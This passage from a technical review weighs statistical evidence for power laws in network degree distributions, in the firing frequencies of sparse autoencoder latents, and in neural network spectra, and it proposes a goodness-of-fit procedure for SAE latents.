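| Exponential | 33% | 26% | 41% |
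| Lognormal | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Stretched exponential | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Power law with cutoff | – | 44% | 56% |

Even the exponential, which isn't heavy-tailed, does better than the power law. The lognormal fits at least as well as the power law in 88% of the data sets, but this is weaker evidence against the power law than it sounds, because an unrestricted lognormal can come arbitrarily close to a power law and so should almost never fit worse. The 88% also includes 40 percentage points of cases where the test favored neither distribution.

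Researchers had used "scale-free" in several senses, so Broido and Clauset defined a series of categories.

| Category | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half of the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | The goodness-of-fit test does not reject the power law in at least half of the graphs | 29% |
| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
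| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with α between 2 and 3 in at least half of the graphs | 10% |
| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of the graphs and Super-Weak in at least 95% | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The categories from Weakest to Strongest are nested. Super-Weak only partly overlaps with them, because a power law can fail the goodness-of-fit test even when no alternative distribution fits better. Based on the published shares, this is the case for about 22% of all data sets.

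Some of the figures people cite come from the preprint, which had 927 data sets and 4,477 graphs and put 52% in the Super-Weak category. Holme's commentary, published on the same day as the final article, reports that 57% of the data sets belong to some scale-free category, but the final figures imply 51%. The article's breakdown of the typical α also contains an error, since its percentages add up to 105% (34% of the data sets below 2, 39% between 2 and 3, and 32% at 3 or above).

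### How robust is the 4%?

A directed network with three graphs qualifies for the Strongest category only if all three meet the criteria, because the category requires at least nine-tenths of them to do so. The goodness-of-fit test wrongly rejects a true power law one time in ten. If the three results were independent, 27% of directed networks with three true power laws would fail for this reason alone. However, correcting for such errors could not raise the share of networks in the Strongest category from 4% to a majority.

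A more serious difficulty is that preferential attachment, the mechanism behind the original claim, doesn't produce three power laws. In a directed version, the number of incoming links follows a power law, but the modeller chooses the number of outgoing links. Broido and Clauset therefore also tried a permissive rule that requires only one qualifying graph. Under this rule, the share of networks in the top category rose from 4% to 18%, and simulated directed networks with preferential attachment fell into it, as they should. The share in the Super-Weak category barely changed, from 46% to 49%.

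The results also depend on which networks are in the collection. Networks of fungi and slime moulds make up 28% of the data sets, and all of them are Not Scale Free. Nobody would expect hubs in these networks, since their links are physical strands that meet at junctions. Of the remaining data sets, 40% reach the Weakest category and 5% the Strongest, while about 29% are Not Scale Free, compared with 49% of the full collection.

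Results also differ greatly by field. Only 8% of technological networks are Not Scale Free, and 28% are Strong, including about half of the snapshots of the Internet. No social network is Strong. Forty-six of the 49 road networks are Not Scale Free, as are all three airport networks.

Broido and Clauset added a check that requires no fitted curve. If α is between 2 and 3, the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree should grow without limit as networks get larger. They found no such general trend across the 3,662 graphs, and many networks with a few hundred nodes had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. The check compares different kinds of network, so the result is evidence against a universal pattern but not against a power law in any particular network.

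Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) reported that network scientists mostly accepted the statistics but disagreed about what they meant. Barabási wrote a long reply. The version posted by Complexity Digest, *Love is All You Need* (2018), opens by calling the work a "fruitless search". According to Holme, the most common objection was that scale-freeness is only well defined for infinitely large networks. On this view, a network is scale-free if its degree distribution would approach a power law as the network kept growing by the same rules.

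### Power laws in the limit

Statisticians already had a definition that suits this view. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, proposed that network science adopt it. A distribution is regularly varying if its exceedance probability has the form

P(x) = ℓ(x)·x^(−(α − 1)),

where ℓ is a slowly varying function. This means that for any fixed t > 0, the ratio ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows. A constant ℓ gives an exact power law. The logarithm also qualifies, although it grows forever. Doubling x raises ln x by 15% at x = 100, by 5% at a million and by 2.5% at a trillion, so on a log-log plot its effect on the slope fades away.

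The standard model of scale-free networks counts as scale-free only under this wider definition. Barabási and Albert's derivation of a power law is approximate, and the exact share of nodes with degree k in their model is proportional to 1/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)). The local exponent of this curve is 2.74 at degree 10 and 2.97 at degree 100, and it approaches 3 as k grows. With enough data, a strict test would therefore reject an exact power law above any fixed cutoff. Voitalov and colleagues compare the search for exact power laws to expecting objects on Earth to follow Newton's laws without friction.

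Their estimates come from extreme value theory, which studies the largest value in a sample. If the maximum of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. A number ξ, the extreme value index, tells them apart. It is positive if and only if the draws come from a regularly varying distribution, and in that case

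ξ = 1/(α − 1),

which is the same as the rank exponent γ. The index is zero for the normal, exponential and lognormal distributions, and negative for many distributions with an upper limit, such as the uniform distribution, where ξ = −1. The sign of ξ therefore separates a power-law tail from a lognormal one, at least with unlimited data.

Voitalov and colleagues use three estimators of ξ. Each sorts the data and concentrates on the κ largest values.

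The **Hill estimator** H is the average of ln(x_i/x_(κ+1)) over the κ largest values, where x_(κ+1) is the next value down. This is the maximum-likelihood formula from earlier, with x_(κ+1) as the lower cutoff. H is always positive, so it can never indicate that there is no power law.

The **moments estimator** removes this limitation by also using the average of the squared logarithms, H₂:

ξ̂ = H + 1 − ½·(1 − H²/H₂)^(−1).

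The formula is easier to read in terms of c, the coefficient of variation that Malevergne and colleagues used to test for a lognormal. Since H₂ = H²(1 + c²), it simplifies to ξ̂ = H + ½(1 − 1/c²). The correction to H is zero for an exact power law and negative for a lognormal tail. For the seven values in the earlier example, with a threshold of 1, the Hill estimate is 0.87 (α = 2.15) and the moments estimate is 0.54 (α = 2.84).

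The **kernel estimator** weights the gaps between the logarithms of neighbouring values in the sorted list. The weights decline smoothly to zero towards the threshold, so the estimate changes less abruptly when the threshold moves. It too has a correction that allows zero or negative estimates.

All three estimators are consistent, which means that they approach the true ξ as the sample grows, whatever the slowly varying function, provided that κ also grows but becomes a vanishing share of the sample. Voitalov and colleagues choose κ with a double bootstrap, a resampling method that estimates which value has the smallest expected error. In their simulations, the three estimators clearly beat the procedure of Clauset and colleagues on distributions that approach a power law slowly, including the degrees in preferential attachment, and did about as well as that procedure on distributions closer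 to a pure power law.

The proofs assume independent draws, but the degrees in a network are not independent. Wang and Resnick (2017), in *Consistency of Hill Estimators in a Linear Preferential Attachment Model*, proved that the Hill estimator also converges for one simple model, in which each new node adds a single link. They could not extend the proof to a slightly more complicated model, though simulations suggested that the result holds there too. Degrees are also whole numbers, which causes a further problem that Voitalov and colleagues avoid by adding a little random noise to each degree.

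They then classified each list of degrees. A list is "not power-law" if any of the three estimates is zero or negative, and "power-law" if all three are above 1/4, which corresponds to α below 5. Any other list is "hardly power-law". If all three are above 1/2, α is below 3 and the variance of the distribution is infinite. The table shows the results for 115 networks from the Koblenz Network Collection, each with more than 1,000 nodes. The bipartite networks have two types of node, such as users and the groups they join, and therefore two lists of degrees.

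| Type of network | Number | Power-law | Power-law with α below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | 35 | 49% | 29% |
| Directed, both lists | 49 | 24% | 6% |
| Directed, at least one list | 49 | 82% | 45% |
| Bipartite, both lists | 31 | 35% | 13% |
| Bipartite, at least one list | 31 | 74% | 55% |

The Internet and links to pages on Stanford's website were power-law with α below 3. Human protein interactions and citations in high-energy physics were power-law with a larger α. The roads of California and a university's email network were not power-law. Voitalov and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are "definitely not" rare. The 49% figure for undirected networks is the easiest to interpret because each network has only one list of degrees, but it represents only 17 of 35 networks.

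### Can a finite sample refute regular variation?

Voitalov and colleagues report no p-values, because they argue that no hypothesis test for regular variation can exist. In the first of their two constructed examples, 99.98% of the values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the remaining 0.02% follow a power law with α = 2. This distribution is regularly varying, but a sample of fewer than 5,000 values will probably contain nothing from the tail, and the estimators return values near −1, as they would for a uniform distribution. The second example is a power law with α = 2 and an exponential cutoff at 500. It isn't regularly varying, but samples of up to about 500 values look as if they came from a distribution that is.

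In a less contrived case, new nodes link to an existing node of degree k with probability proportional to k^1.15, so they favour popular nodes slightly more than in proportion to their degree. The resulting degree distribution is not regularly varying, but with an average degree of 4, the departure from a power law would become visible only in a network of about 10^17 nodes.

The argument is correct, as a short proof shows. Suppose that the degrees follow a lognormal and that a test uses n of them. Replacing the top 1/(1,000n) of the lognormal with a power-law tail makes the distribution regularly varying, because regular variation depends only on the far tail. A sample of n values has at most a 0.1% chance of including any from the replaced part, so the two distributions give identical data at least 99.9% of the time. A test that rejects regularly varying distributions no more than 5% of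 the time can therefore reject the lognormal no more than 5.1% of the time. The same holds for every other distribution that is not regularly varying, so the test would be useless.

The proof also creates a problem for defenders of scale-free networks. If no finite set of degrees can count against regular variation, none can provide strong evidence for it either. A node in a network of n nodes can have at most n − 1 neighbours, so there is no limit of large degrees to examine. Regular variation is therefore a claim about a process that could go on adding nodes, rather than about the observed network.

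Such a claim gains testable content if it includes how quickly the slow variation fades. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Extended Scale-Free Networks*, do this by proposing the exceedance probability

P(x) = [x(1 + δ − δ·x^τ)]^(−1/ξ), with τ < 0.

The last term in the brackets shrinks as x grows, so the tail approaches a power law at a speed set by τ. They fitted this curve to data from Twitter (81,306 nodes) and Google+ (107,614 nodes) and found τ = −1 for both, with a tail exponent of α ≈ 2.32 for Twitter. By their calculation, randomly sampling nodes from a scale-free network should also give τ = −1. The curve could not fit a Facebook sample of 4,039 nodes, whose distribution bent too strongly. A three-parameter family can fail in this way, and the bootstrap test described earlier would work for it.

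Predictions about how a network's largest degree grows can also be tested. In a power law with α = 2.5, the typical largest degree rises by a factor of 10^(1/1.5) ≈ 4.6 each time the number of nodes grows tenfold. For a lognormal with σ = 2, the factor falls from about 3.5 between 1,000 and 10,000 nodes to 3.0 and then 2.7 over the next two tenfold increases. A single maximum is too noisy to show this decline, but a long series of snapshots of a growing network might. Voitalov and colleagues list using such series as an open problem.

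Whatever the limits of formal testing, their own classification sorts networks into power-law and not power-law, so it also needs checking against specific alternatives such as the lognormal. For a lognormal the true ξ is 0, but the estimators approach it extremely slowly. If σ = 2 and the estimators use the top 1% of a large sample, the Hill estimate is about 0.68 and the moments estimate is about 0.58. Both are far above the threshold of 1/4 and would even imply infinite variance. With the same top 1%, the moments estimate exceeds 1/4 for any lognormal with σ above about 1.01. Using more of the sample would change these numbers somewhat, but some of the 49% could easily be broad lognormals. The classification does establish that the tail is very heavy over the observed range.

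### Does the cutoff grow with the network?

A cutoff at high degrees need not count against a scale-free process. If it stays at the same degree however large the network becomes, there is no power law in the limit. If it moves outwards as the network grows, there may be one. Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tried to distinguish these cases with finite-size scaling, a method that physicists developed for phase transitions. They assume that the exceedance probability in a network of N nodes is

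P(k, N) = k^(−(α − 1))·f(k·N^d), with d < 0.

The function f is nearly constant at low degrees and drops sharply once k reaches the order of N^(−d). If this is right, the curves for networks of different sizes coincide when P·k^(α − 1) is plotted against k·N^d.

Most real networks are available at only one size, so Serafino and colleagues drew random subnetworks from each network, 100 with a quarter of its nodes, 100 with half and 100 with three-quarters. They averaged the degree distributions at each size and discarded degrees below the cutoff from the KS rule, where sampling distorts the distribution most. They then searched for the α and d that made the curves match best. The score S is the average squared distance between the curves and a common master curve, in units of the measurement error, so it should be around 1 if the curves coincide.

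A second test uses the averages of successive powers of the degree k. The average of k^i divided by the average of k^(i − 1) should grow as N^(−d) for large enough i. Measuring size by the number of links instead of nodes should give the same d. A network is strongly scale-free if S is at most 1 and the two values of d agree within one standard error, and weakly scale-free if S is at most 3 and they agree within three standard errors.

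The method worked on two standard models. It classified 98% of 1,000 networks grown by preferential attachment as strongly scale-free and the rest as weakly scale-free. It classified all 1,000 classical random graphs as not scale-free.

Serafino and colleagues then applied it to 185 networks from the two collections used in the earlier studies. They kept only one or a few networks from each group of nearly identical ones, and left out the fungal networks. They classified 27% as strongly scale-free, 23% as weakly scale-free and 50% as not scale-free.

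| Type of network | Number | Strong | Weak | Not scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 30 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Computer | 13 | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| Web links | 14 | 22% | 21% | 57% |
| Text | 11 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Social | 39 | 13% | 18% | 69% |
| Infrastructure | 12 | 0% | 17% | 83% |

This is better evidence for a growing cutoff than a single fit would be, but the sizes differ by at most a factor of four. Serafino and colleagues found that d is close to −1/α in real networks, so for α = 2.5 a fourfold increase in size would raise the cutoff by a factor of only 1.7. The subnetworks are also thinned copies of the finished network and may not resemble it at an earlier stage of growth.

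The method requires only ln N nodes in the tail, which is ten for a network of 10,000, whereas Broido and Clauset required 50 for their Weak category. Lognormal distributions can also pass. The method rejected one with σ = 0.8, whose S was 5.0, but it rejected a smaller share of lognormals as σ increased, until it could hardly distinguish them from power laws.

### Definition or data?

The three studies used different collections of networks, but each applied more than one criterion to the same networks, so comparing results within a study shows how much the definition of "scale-free" matters.

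| Collection | Criterion | Share that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Broido and Clauset, 928 data sets | Strongest | 4% |
| Same | Strong, with one graph enough | 18% |
| Same | Power law not rejected in at least half of the graphs | 29% |
| Same, without fungal networks | Power law not rejected in at least half of the graphs | 40% |
| Voitalov and colleagues, 35 undirected networks | All three estimates imply α below 3 | 29% |
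| Same | All three estimates imply α below 5 | 49% |
| Serafino and colleagues, 185 networks | Strong | 27% |
| Same | Strong or weak | 50% |

Requiring only one of a network's lists of degrees to qualify, instead of every list, makes Broido and Clauset's top category more than four times as large on the same data. Among Voitalov and colleagues' directed networks, the same change raises the share that qualifies from 24% to 82%. The right rule depends on the claim. Someone who studies how web pages gain popularity needs only the incoming links, but a claim about the whole network has to cover the outgoing links too.

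Much of the remaining difference comes from which networks are in the collection. Broido and Clauset found that 63% of biological networks are Not Scale Free, while Serafino and colleagues found only 30%. About 260 of Broido and Clauset's roughly 500 biological data sets come from fungi and slime moulds, and only about a quarter of the others are Not Scale Free. A later study by Jerez-Lillo and colleagues counted lists of degrees instead of data sets. More than half of these lists came from technological networks, which raised the overall pass rate.

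Newer publications have not settled the matter. *The Truth about Power Laws* (2021) argues that power laws are ubiquitous by deriving one from a model of network growth. The derivation shows how a power law could arise, but not that real networks have one. *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025) still presents power-law degree distributions as an established finding about many complex networks.

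The studies agree much more about particular kinds of network than about what share of all networks are scale-free. Under all three methods, the evidence for scale-free structure is good for the Internet and poor for roads. Social networks, one of Barabási and Albert's first examples, seldom qualify. Broido and Clauset placed none in their Strong category, and Serafino and colleagues classified 69% of theirs as not scale-free. These networks are therefore evidence against a universal power law even if the power law need not be exact.

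## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders fire with power-law frequencies?

Every latent of a sparse autoencoder has a firing frequency, much as every node of a network has a degree, so the methods for testing degree distributions apply almost unchanged. But the published claims about latents rely on an older practice, in which researchers rank the latents from most to least frequent, fit a line or curve to the rank plot, and report R².

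### Three published fits

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released. The fitted curve is a shifted version of Zipf's law,

f_r ∝ 1/(r + b)^γ,

where f_r is the frequency of the r-th most common latent and the shift b flattens the curve at the lowest ranks. For SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations, Ayonrinde found γ ≈ 1.0 and b ≈ 6.8. The usual values for English words are 1 and 2.7. R² was 0.982 for the whole curve and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired much less often than the curve predicts.

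Some flattening at the top is unavoidable because no latent can fire more than once per token. One of the dictionary sizes Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small has 32,768 latents with 32 active at a time, so the frequencies must add up to 32. If they fell exactly as 1/r, the most common latent would have to fire 2.9 times per token. With a shift of 6.8, it would fire on 49% of tokens.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a general "dictionary power law hypothesis". They trained three TopK SAEs on activations from the second layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents and 64, 128 and 256 active per token. They counted firings on 100,000 new tokens and fitted straight lines to log frequency against log rank. The rank exponents ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, which corresponds to density exponents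 from 2.00 to 1.83, and R² ranged from 0.868 to 0.887. They say the power law holds approximately in the central region and frequency drops sharply among the rarest latents, but they call the evidence for their hypothesis strong.

Han, Park and Seo (2026) report a third fit, this time for images, in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, which uses an SAE with 18,432 latents to search collections of photographs. They counted the images in which each latent appears and fitted a line to the log-log rank plot for each of seven collections. The exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32 and R² from 0.917 to 0.973. They take these results as confirmation of a heavy-tailed structure.

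Much of that structure may come from the counting method. An average image activates about 3,133 latents somewhere in it, or 17% of the dictionary, but the search system keeps only the 16 strongest. Before this filter, the average latent appears in 17% of images, so the most common one can be at most about six times as common as the average. After the filter, between 527 and 3,240 latents appear, depending on the collection, and the fits leave out the rest, at least 82% of the dictionary.

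### From a fit to an assumption

Other researchers have begun to build the power law into their experiments. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created artificial activations from 16,384 known features to check which ones an SAE recovers. By default, the features' firing probabilities fall as a power of rank, within limits of 0.4 and 0.0005. The paper cites Ayonrinde among its reasons for this choice, but its exponent is 0.5, about half of what Ayonrinde measured. In one experiment they multiplied all the probabilities by a constant, which doesn't change the distribution's shape. Their software also offers linear, uniform and constant probabilities, so one could easily check whether the ranking of SAE designs depends on the power law.

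Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also used artificial features with Zipfian frequencies, and justified the choice with a plot of how often tokens occur in text. In a more realistic version with 50,000 groups of features, they added a second, steeper phase. The groups' frequencies fall roughly as rank to the power −1.05 up to rank 40,000 and then as rank to the power −30, so they drop by a factor of about 800 between ranks 40,000 and 50,000. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) presents a theory of how SAEs scale that also assumes power-law frequencies.

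### A lognormal gives a similar curve

A straight middle with a steep end is also what a lognormal looks like on a rank plot. In a dictionary of n latents, the r-th most common latent has a share r/n of the latents at or above it. If the frequencies are lognormal, its frequency is therefore given by

ln f_r = μ + σ·z, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability r/n.

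For n = 32,768, rank 1,000 corresponds to the top 3.1% (z = 1.87) and rank 10,000 to the top 30.5% (z = 0.51). With σ = 2, ln f falls by 2 × 1.36 = 2.73 between these ranks while ln r rises by 2.30, so the average slope is −1.18. The table shows the absolute values of the slopes for this lognormal and for Ayonrinde's curve.

| Ranks | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Shifted Zipf curve, γ = 1, b = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
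| 1 to 10 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 5.40 | 1.00 |

The lognormal is flat at the top, has a slope near 1 in the middle and drops steeply at the end, so it accounts for the drop without a separate explanation. The reported shape is therefore compatible with a lognormal, but other distributions could produce it too.

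The R² values provide a little more evidence. A line fitted to the log-log rank plot of a large lognormal sample, with each latent weighted equally, has a slope of −0.90σ and an R² of about 0.82. This R² is the same for all values of μ and σ, because changing them only shifts or stretches the vertical axis. For a true power law, R² would be close to 1. If Peter and Søgaard's regressions cover all the latents that fired, their R² values of 0.87 to 0.89 are closer to the lognormal's than to the power law's.

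Ayonrinde's R² of 0.996 is evidence against a lognormal if it was calculated from the logarithms of the frequencies. Between ranks 100 and 20,000, a straight line fitted to a lognormal rank plot has an R² of only 0.96 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, or 0.985 for one of 131,072, so the measured curve would be straighter over these middle ranks than any lognormal. An R² calculated from the raw frequencies would depend mostly on the few most common latents and could be very high for either a lognormal or a power law.

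Gao and colleagues instead found approximately lognormal frequencies in their SAEs. They counted firings over 15 million tokens and plotted a histogram of the logarithms, which looked approximately Gaussian, but they did not test the fit. They also measured each latent's importance, defined as its average squared activation, and found that the logarithm of importance looks a bit more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. An exponential upper tail in the logarithms corresponds to a power-law tail in the values, so a power law may suit importance better than frequency. However, Peter and Søgaard's straight-line fits were worse for squared activation, with R² between 0.741 and 0.857.

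The frequencies of the most common latents don't show whether the distribution is a power law or a lognormal. With 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, a lognormal with σ = 2 predicts that the top three fire on about 40%, 29% and 23% of tokens, while the shifted Zipf curve predicts 49%, 43% and 39%. Gao and colleagues found about 40%, 35% and 30% in dictionaries of various sizes trained on GPT-2 small. The first two of these latents respond to late and early positions in the text, and the third to the first token.

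A histogram is more informative than a rank plot here. If the frequencies follow a power law with γ = 1, the number of latents above a given frequency is inversely proportional to that frequency. If each bin spans a factor of 22 in frequency, it should therefore hold 22 times as many latents as the next higher-frequency bin. Song and colleagues published counts in bins of almost exactly this width for a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model. The third column gives the counts expected from a lognormal with σ ≈ 1.8, chosen to match the boundaries of the middle bin.

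| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 50 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 2,619 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 10,013 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 3,486 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 95 |

The counts rise to a peak and then fall, which rules out a power law for the dictionary as a whole, because under any power law they would keep rising towards the rare end. A power law could still hold above the peak, among the few thousand most common latents. The lognormal fits much better, but not exactly. It predicts nearly three times as many very common latents as were observed and too few very rare ones, and chance cannot explain either gap in a sample of 16,263 latents.

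### What distorts the measured frequencies

Some of these deviations may come from estimating frequencies with a limited sample of tokens. Peter and Søgaard's three dictionaries all have one active latent for every 256, so the average latent fires about 390 times in 100,000 tokens. But if the frequencies were lognormal with σ = 2, the median latent would fire 53 times, a fifth of the latents would fire fewer than ten times, and about 2% would never fire. For a latent expected to fire ten times, the estimated frequency has a relative standard error of about 32%. Sorting such noisy counts adds the rank bias discussed earlier, and latents that never fire drop out of the plot.

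Neighbouring tokens also tend to share a topic, so the sample is effectively smaller than its token count. Peter and Søgaard trained on passages of up to 512 tokens, and if their test data had the same format, 100,000 tokens would be only about 200 passages. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is about a specialised subject, and a latent fires on a tenth of the tokens in those passages and nowhere else. Its true frequency is 1 in 10,000, so it should fire about ten times in the sample. But there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 passages is about the subject, and then the latent never fires. If one passage is, the latent fires about 50 times and looks five times as common as it is. Taking more tokens from the same passages would not correct either error.

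Training directly affects how often the rarest latents fire. Gao and colleagues add a term to the training loss that encourages dead latents to help with the reconstruction. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, and note that this makes 1 in 10 million a rough minimum frequency. Ayonrinde reports that about 90% of the latents in their largest dictionary died without such measures, and 7% died with them. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trains SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, reports no dead latents at the end of training. A steep drop at the end of a rank plot may therefore reflect how aggressively the training revived unused latents.

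Two of Ayonrinde's own training methods use the fitted Zipf curve to shape how often latents fire. One adds a loss term for latents in the rarest quarter that fire less than 60% as often as the curve predicts, which pushes the frequencies towards the curve. The other, called Feature Choice, uses the curve to fix how many tokens in each batch a latent fires on. The frequencies of a Feature Choice SAE therefore follow the curve by construction and cannot count as evidence for it. Ayonrinde found that the Zipf version preserved the language model's performance better than a version with equal frequencies, by more than about 10 percentage points on the usual score. This shows that unequal frequencies are better than equal ones, but Ayonrinde did not try a lognormal.

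Fixing the number of active latents also distorts the high-frequency end of the distribution, because under TopK a latent's frequency depends on how strongly the other latents activate. Gao and colleagues suspect that the two most common latents in GPT-2 small would fire even more often without this limit. The choice of SAE affects the low-frequency end. On the same Pythia activations, Song and colleagues found that a standard SAE, which uses a penalty instead of a fixed k, had a larger share of its latents in the lowest frequency bins than a TopK SAE. The distribution therefore depends partly on the SAE, not only on the language model.

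Part of the pattern exists before training. Ayonrinde plotted how often an SAE's latents fired at initialisation, when its weights were still random. The frequencies dropped sharply below the Zipf curve at about rank 3,000, compared with about rank 24,000 after training. Ayonrinde suggests that a form of preferential attachment extends the curve, because latents that happen to fire often at first receive more training signal, become more useful and so fire more. This is a plausible explanation of the change, but if a few thousand latents already lie near the curve when their weights are random, the SAE can't have learned that part of the pattern.

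The last difficulty is that latents may not correspond to the features that the language model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,200 artificial features in a space of 100 dimensions. Their firing probabilities were drawn from a log-uniform distribution between about 3 in a million and 6%, so that every tenfold range contained the same number of features. The paper compared four kinds of SAE, each trained with 3,200 latents, of which the correct number were active on average. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

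A log-uniform distribution is a truncated power law with α = 1, but its rank plot is far from straight on log-log axes. With these limits, the slope is about −0.3 at rank 100, −1 at rank 320 and −3 at rank 1,000. This shape can't be seen in the latents of an SAE that misses most of the rare features. Song and colleagues found a related bias in their artificial data, where the number of SAE latents representing a group of features grew roughly as the 1.4th power of the group's frequency. We could therefore fit the frequencies of latents perfectly and still not know the frequencies of the underlying features.

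### A proper test

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that runs a goodness-of-fit test or a likelihood-ratio test on firing frequencies. A dictionary has far more latents than most of the datasets Clauset and colleagues examined had data points, so a lack of data is not the obstacle. A suitable test could go as follows.

1. **Choose the tokens.** Take them from text that the SAE has not seen, and use only one token, or a few widely spaced ones, from each document. The firings of a latent are then close to independent. With 100 million tokens, as in the counts by Sun and colleagues, a latent with a frequency of 1 in a million has a standard error of about 10%.

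2. **Keep the counts for every latent, including zeros.** Set a minimum count, such as 100, before looking at the curve, and report how many latents fall below it. The power law can then be tested only above the corresponding frequency. Dropping only the zeros would leave the noisiest latents in the fit.

3. **Plot a histogram of the log frequencies.** If it has a peak, as in the data of Song and colleagues, the lower cutoff x_min must lie above the peak. A second peak at very low frequencies, which Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 but Gao and colleagues did not see, would suggest a separate population of nearly dead latents.

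4. **Fit a truncated power law by maximum likelihood.** The upper limit is a frequency of 1, and x_min comes from the KS search or from the method of Corral and Deluca. The fit should use the distribution of frequencies, since fitting the ranks would bring back the rank bias. Report the number of latents above x_min and the share of all firings they account for.

5. **Run the bootstrap.** For each artificial latent, draw a frequency from the fitted distribution and then draw a count from a binomial distribution with the real number of tokens, so that the artificial data contain the same counting noise. Repeat the search for x_min every time. For a TopK SAE, discard artificial datasets whose frequencies add up to a total far from the real one. When α is near 2, a few common latents can change the total considerably.

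6. **Compare the alternatives.** Fit a lognormal, a stretched exponential and a power law with a cutoff above the same x_min and with the same upper limit, and calculate the likelihood ratios. The shifted Zipf curve belongs on the list too, because it is the form that Ayonrinde proposed and it differs from a pure power law among the most common latents.

7. **Repeat everything with other SAEs.** Latents from one dictionary are not independent draws, so the spread between several training runs is a better guide to the uncertainty than a formula. Rare latents vary the most. When Song and colleagues matched the latents of separate runs, the average similarity of their directions was 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common. The runs should also cover different values of k, different dictionary sizes and at least one SAE without TopK.

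8. **Include a control.** An SAE at initialisation shows how much of the curve random weights produce. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs whose decoder directions stay random throughout, and these scored almost as well as ordinary ones on several standard measures. If they produced the same frequency curve, it would say little about what an SAE learns.

An easy way to compare these distributions would be to calculate the coefficient of variation c, which Malevergne and colleagues used for cities and which requires only a list of frequencies. For the 10,000 most common latents in a dictionary of 32,768, c should be about 1.00 under a pure power law, 0.99 under Ayonrinde's curve, and 0.81 if a single lognormal describes the whole dictionary, whatever the lognormal's σ. The standard error is about 0.01, so the first two are hard to tell apart, but both would be easy to distinguish from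 the lognormal. The SAEs that Ayonrinde fitted are public, so anyone could calculate c by counting their firings on enough text.

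## Do the spectra of neural networks follow power laws?

Eigenvalues are not independent of one another, unlike the firing frequencies of latents, which are at least roughly independent. Most of the exponents reported for spectra also come from fitting a straight line to part of the spectrum, often with no stated rule for choosing that part.

### Why eigenvalues are awkward data

As mentioned earlier, neighbouring eigenvalues of random matrices tend to be spaced apart. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, checked whether this also holds for trained image classifiers. They took the singular values of each weight matrix W, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and rescaled them so that the average gap was 1. The gaps s closely followed the formula for random matrices,

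p(s) = (πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4).

Under this formula, fewer than 1% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with almost 10% for independent draws. The number of eigenvalues in a given stretch of the spectrum also varies much less. In theory, if a stretch is expected to hold 100 eigenvalues, the standard deviation of the count is 1.2 for a random matrix and 10 for independent draws.

The bootstrap test assumes more scatter than a spectrum has, so passing it is weak evidence that the spectrum follows a power law, and a rejection is probably stronger evidence against one than the p-value indicates. The few largest eigenvalues may scatter more than the rest, so the size of this effect in the tail is uncertain.

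A layer with 768 activations has 768 eigenvalues, whether the researcher uses a million tokens or a billion. More data make the estimates of those eigenvalues more accurate, because a small sample spreads them out. Suppose the true variance is the same in each of 1,000 dimensions. With 2,000 samples, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9 times the true value, which looks like a steep decline on a rank plot. With 20,000 samples, they range from about 0.6 to 1.5 times the true value.

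Morales, Di Santo and Muñoz found a similar effect in brain recordings (*Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics*, 2021). Their exponents stabilized only with more than about 20 time samples per neuron, and fewer samples usually gave steeper spectra. Since the distortion is worst among the smallest eigenvalues, researchers usually leave those out of the fit. Many also leave out the largest, and the exponent can depend heavily on both choices.

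The density exponent of the eigenvalues is 1 + 1/γ, as for any other ranked list. Studies of activations usually report the rank exponent, while studies of weights usually report the density exponent, and both tend to use the symbol α. Exponents for singular values and eigenvalues can also be confused, because taking square roots halves the rank exponent.

### The 1/n law in the mouse visual cortex

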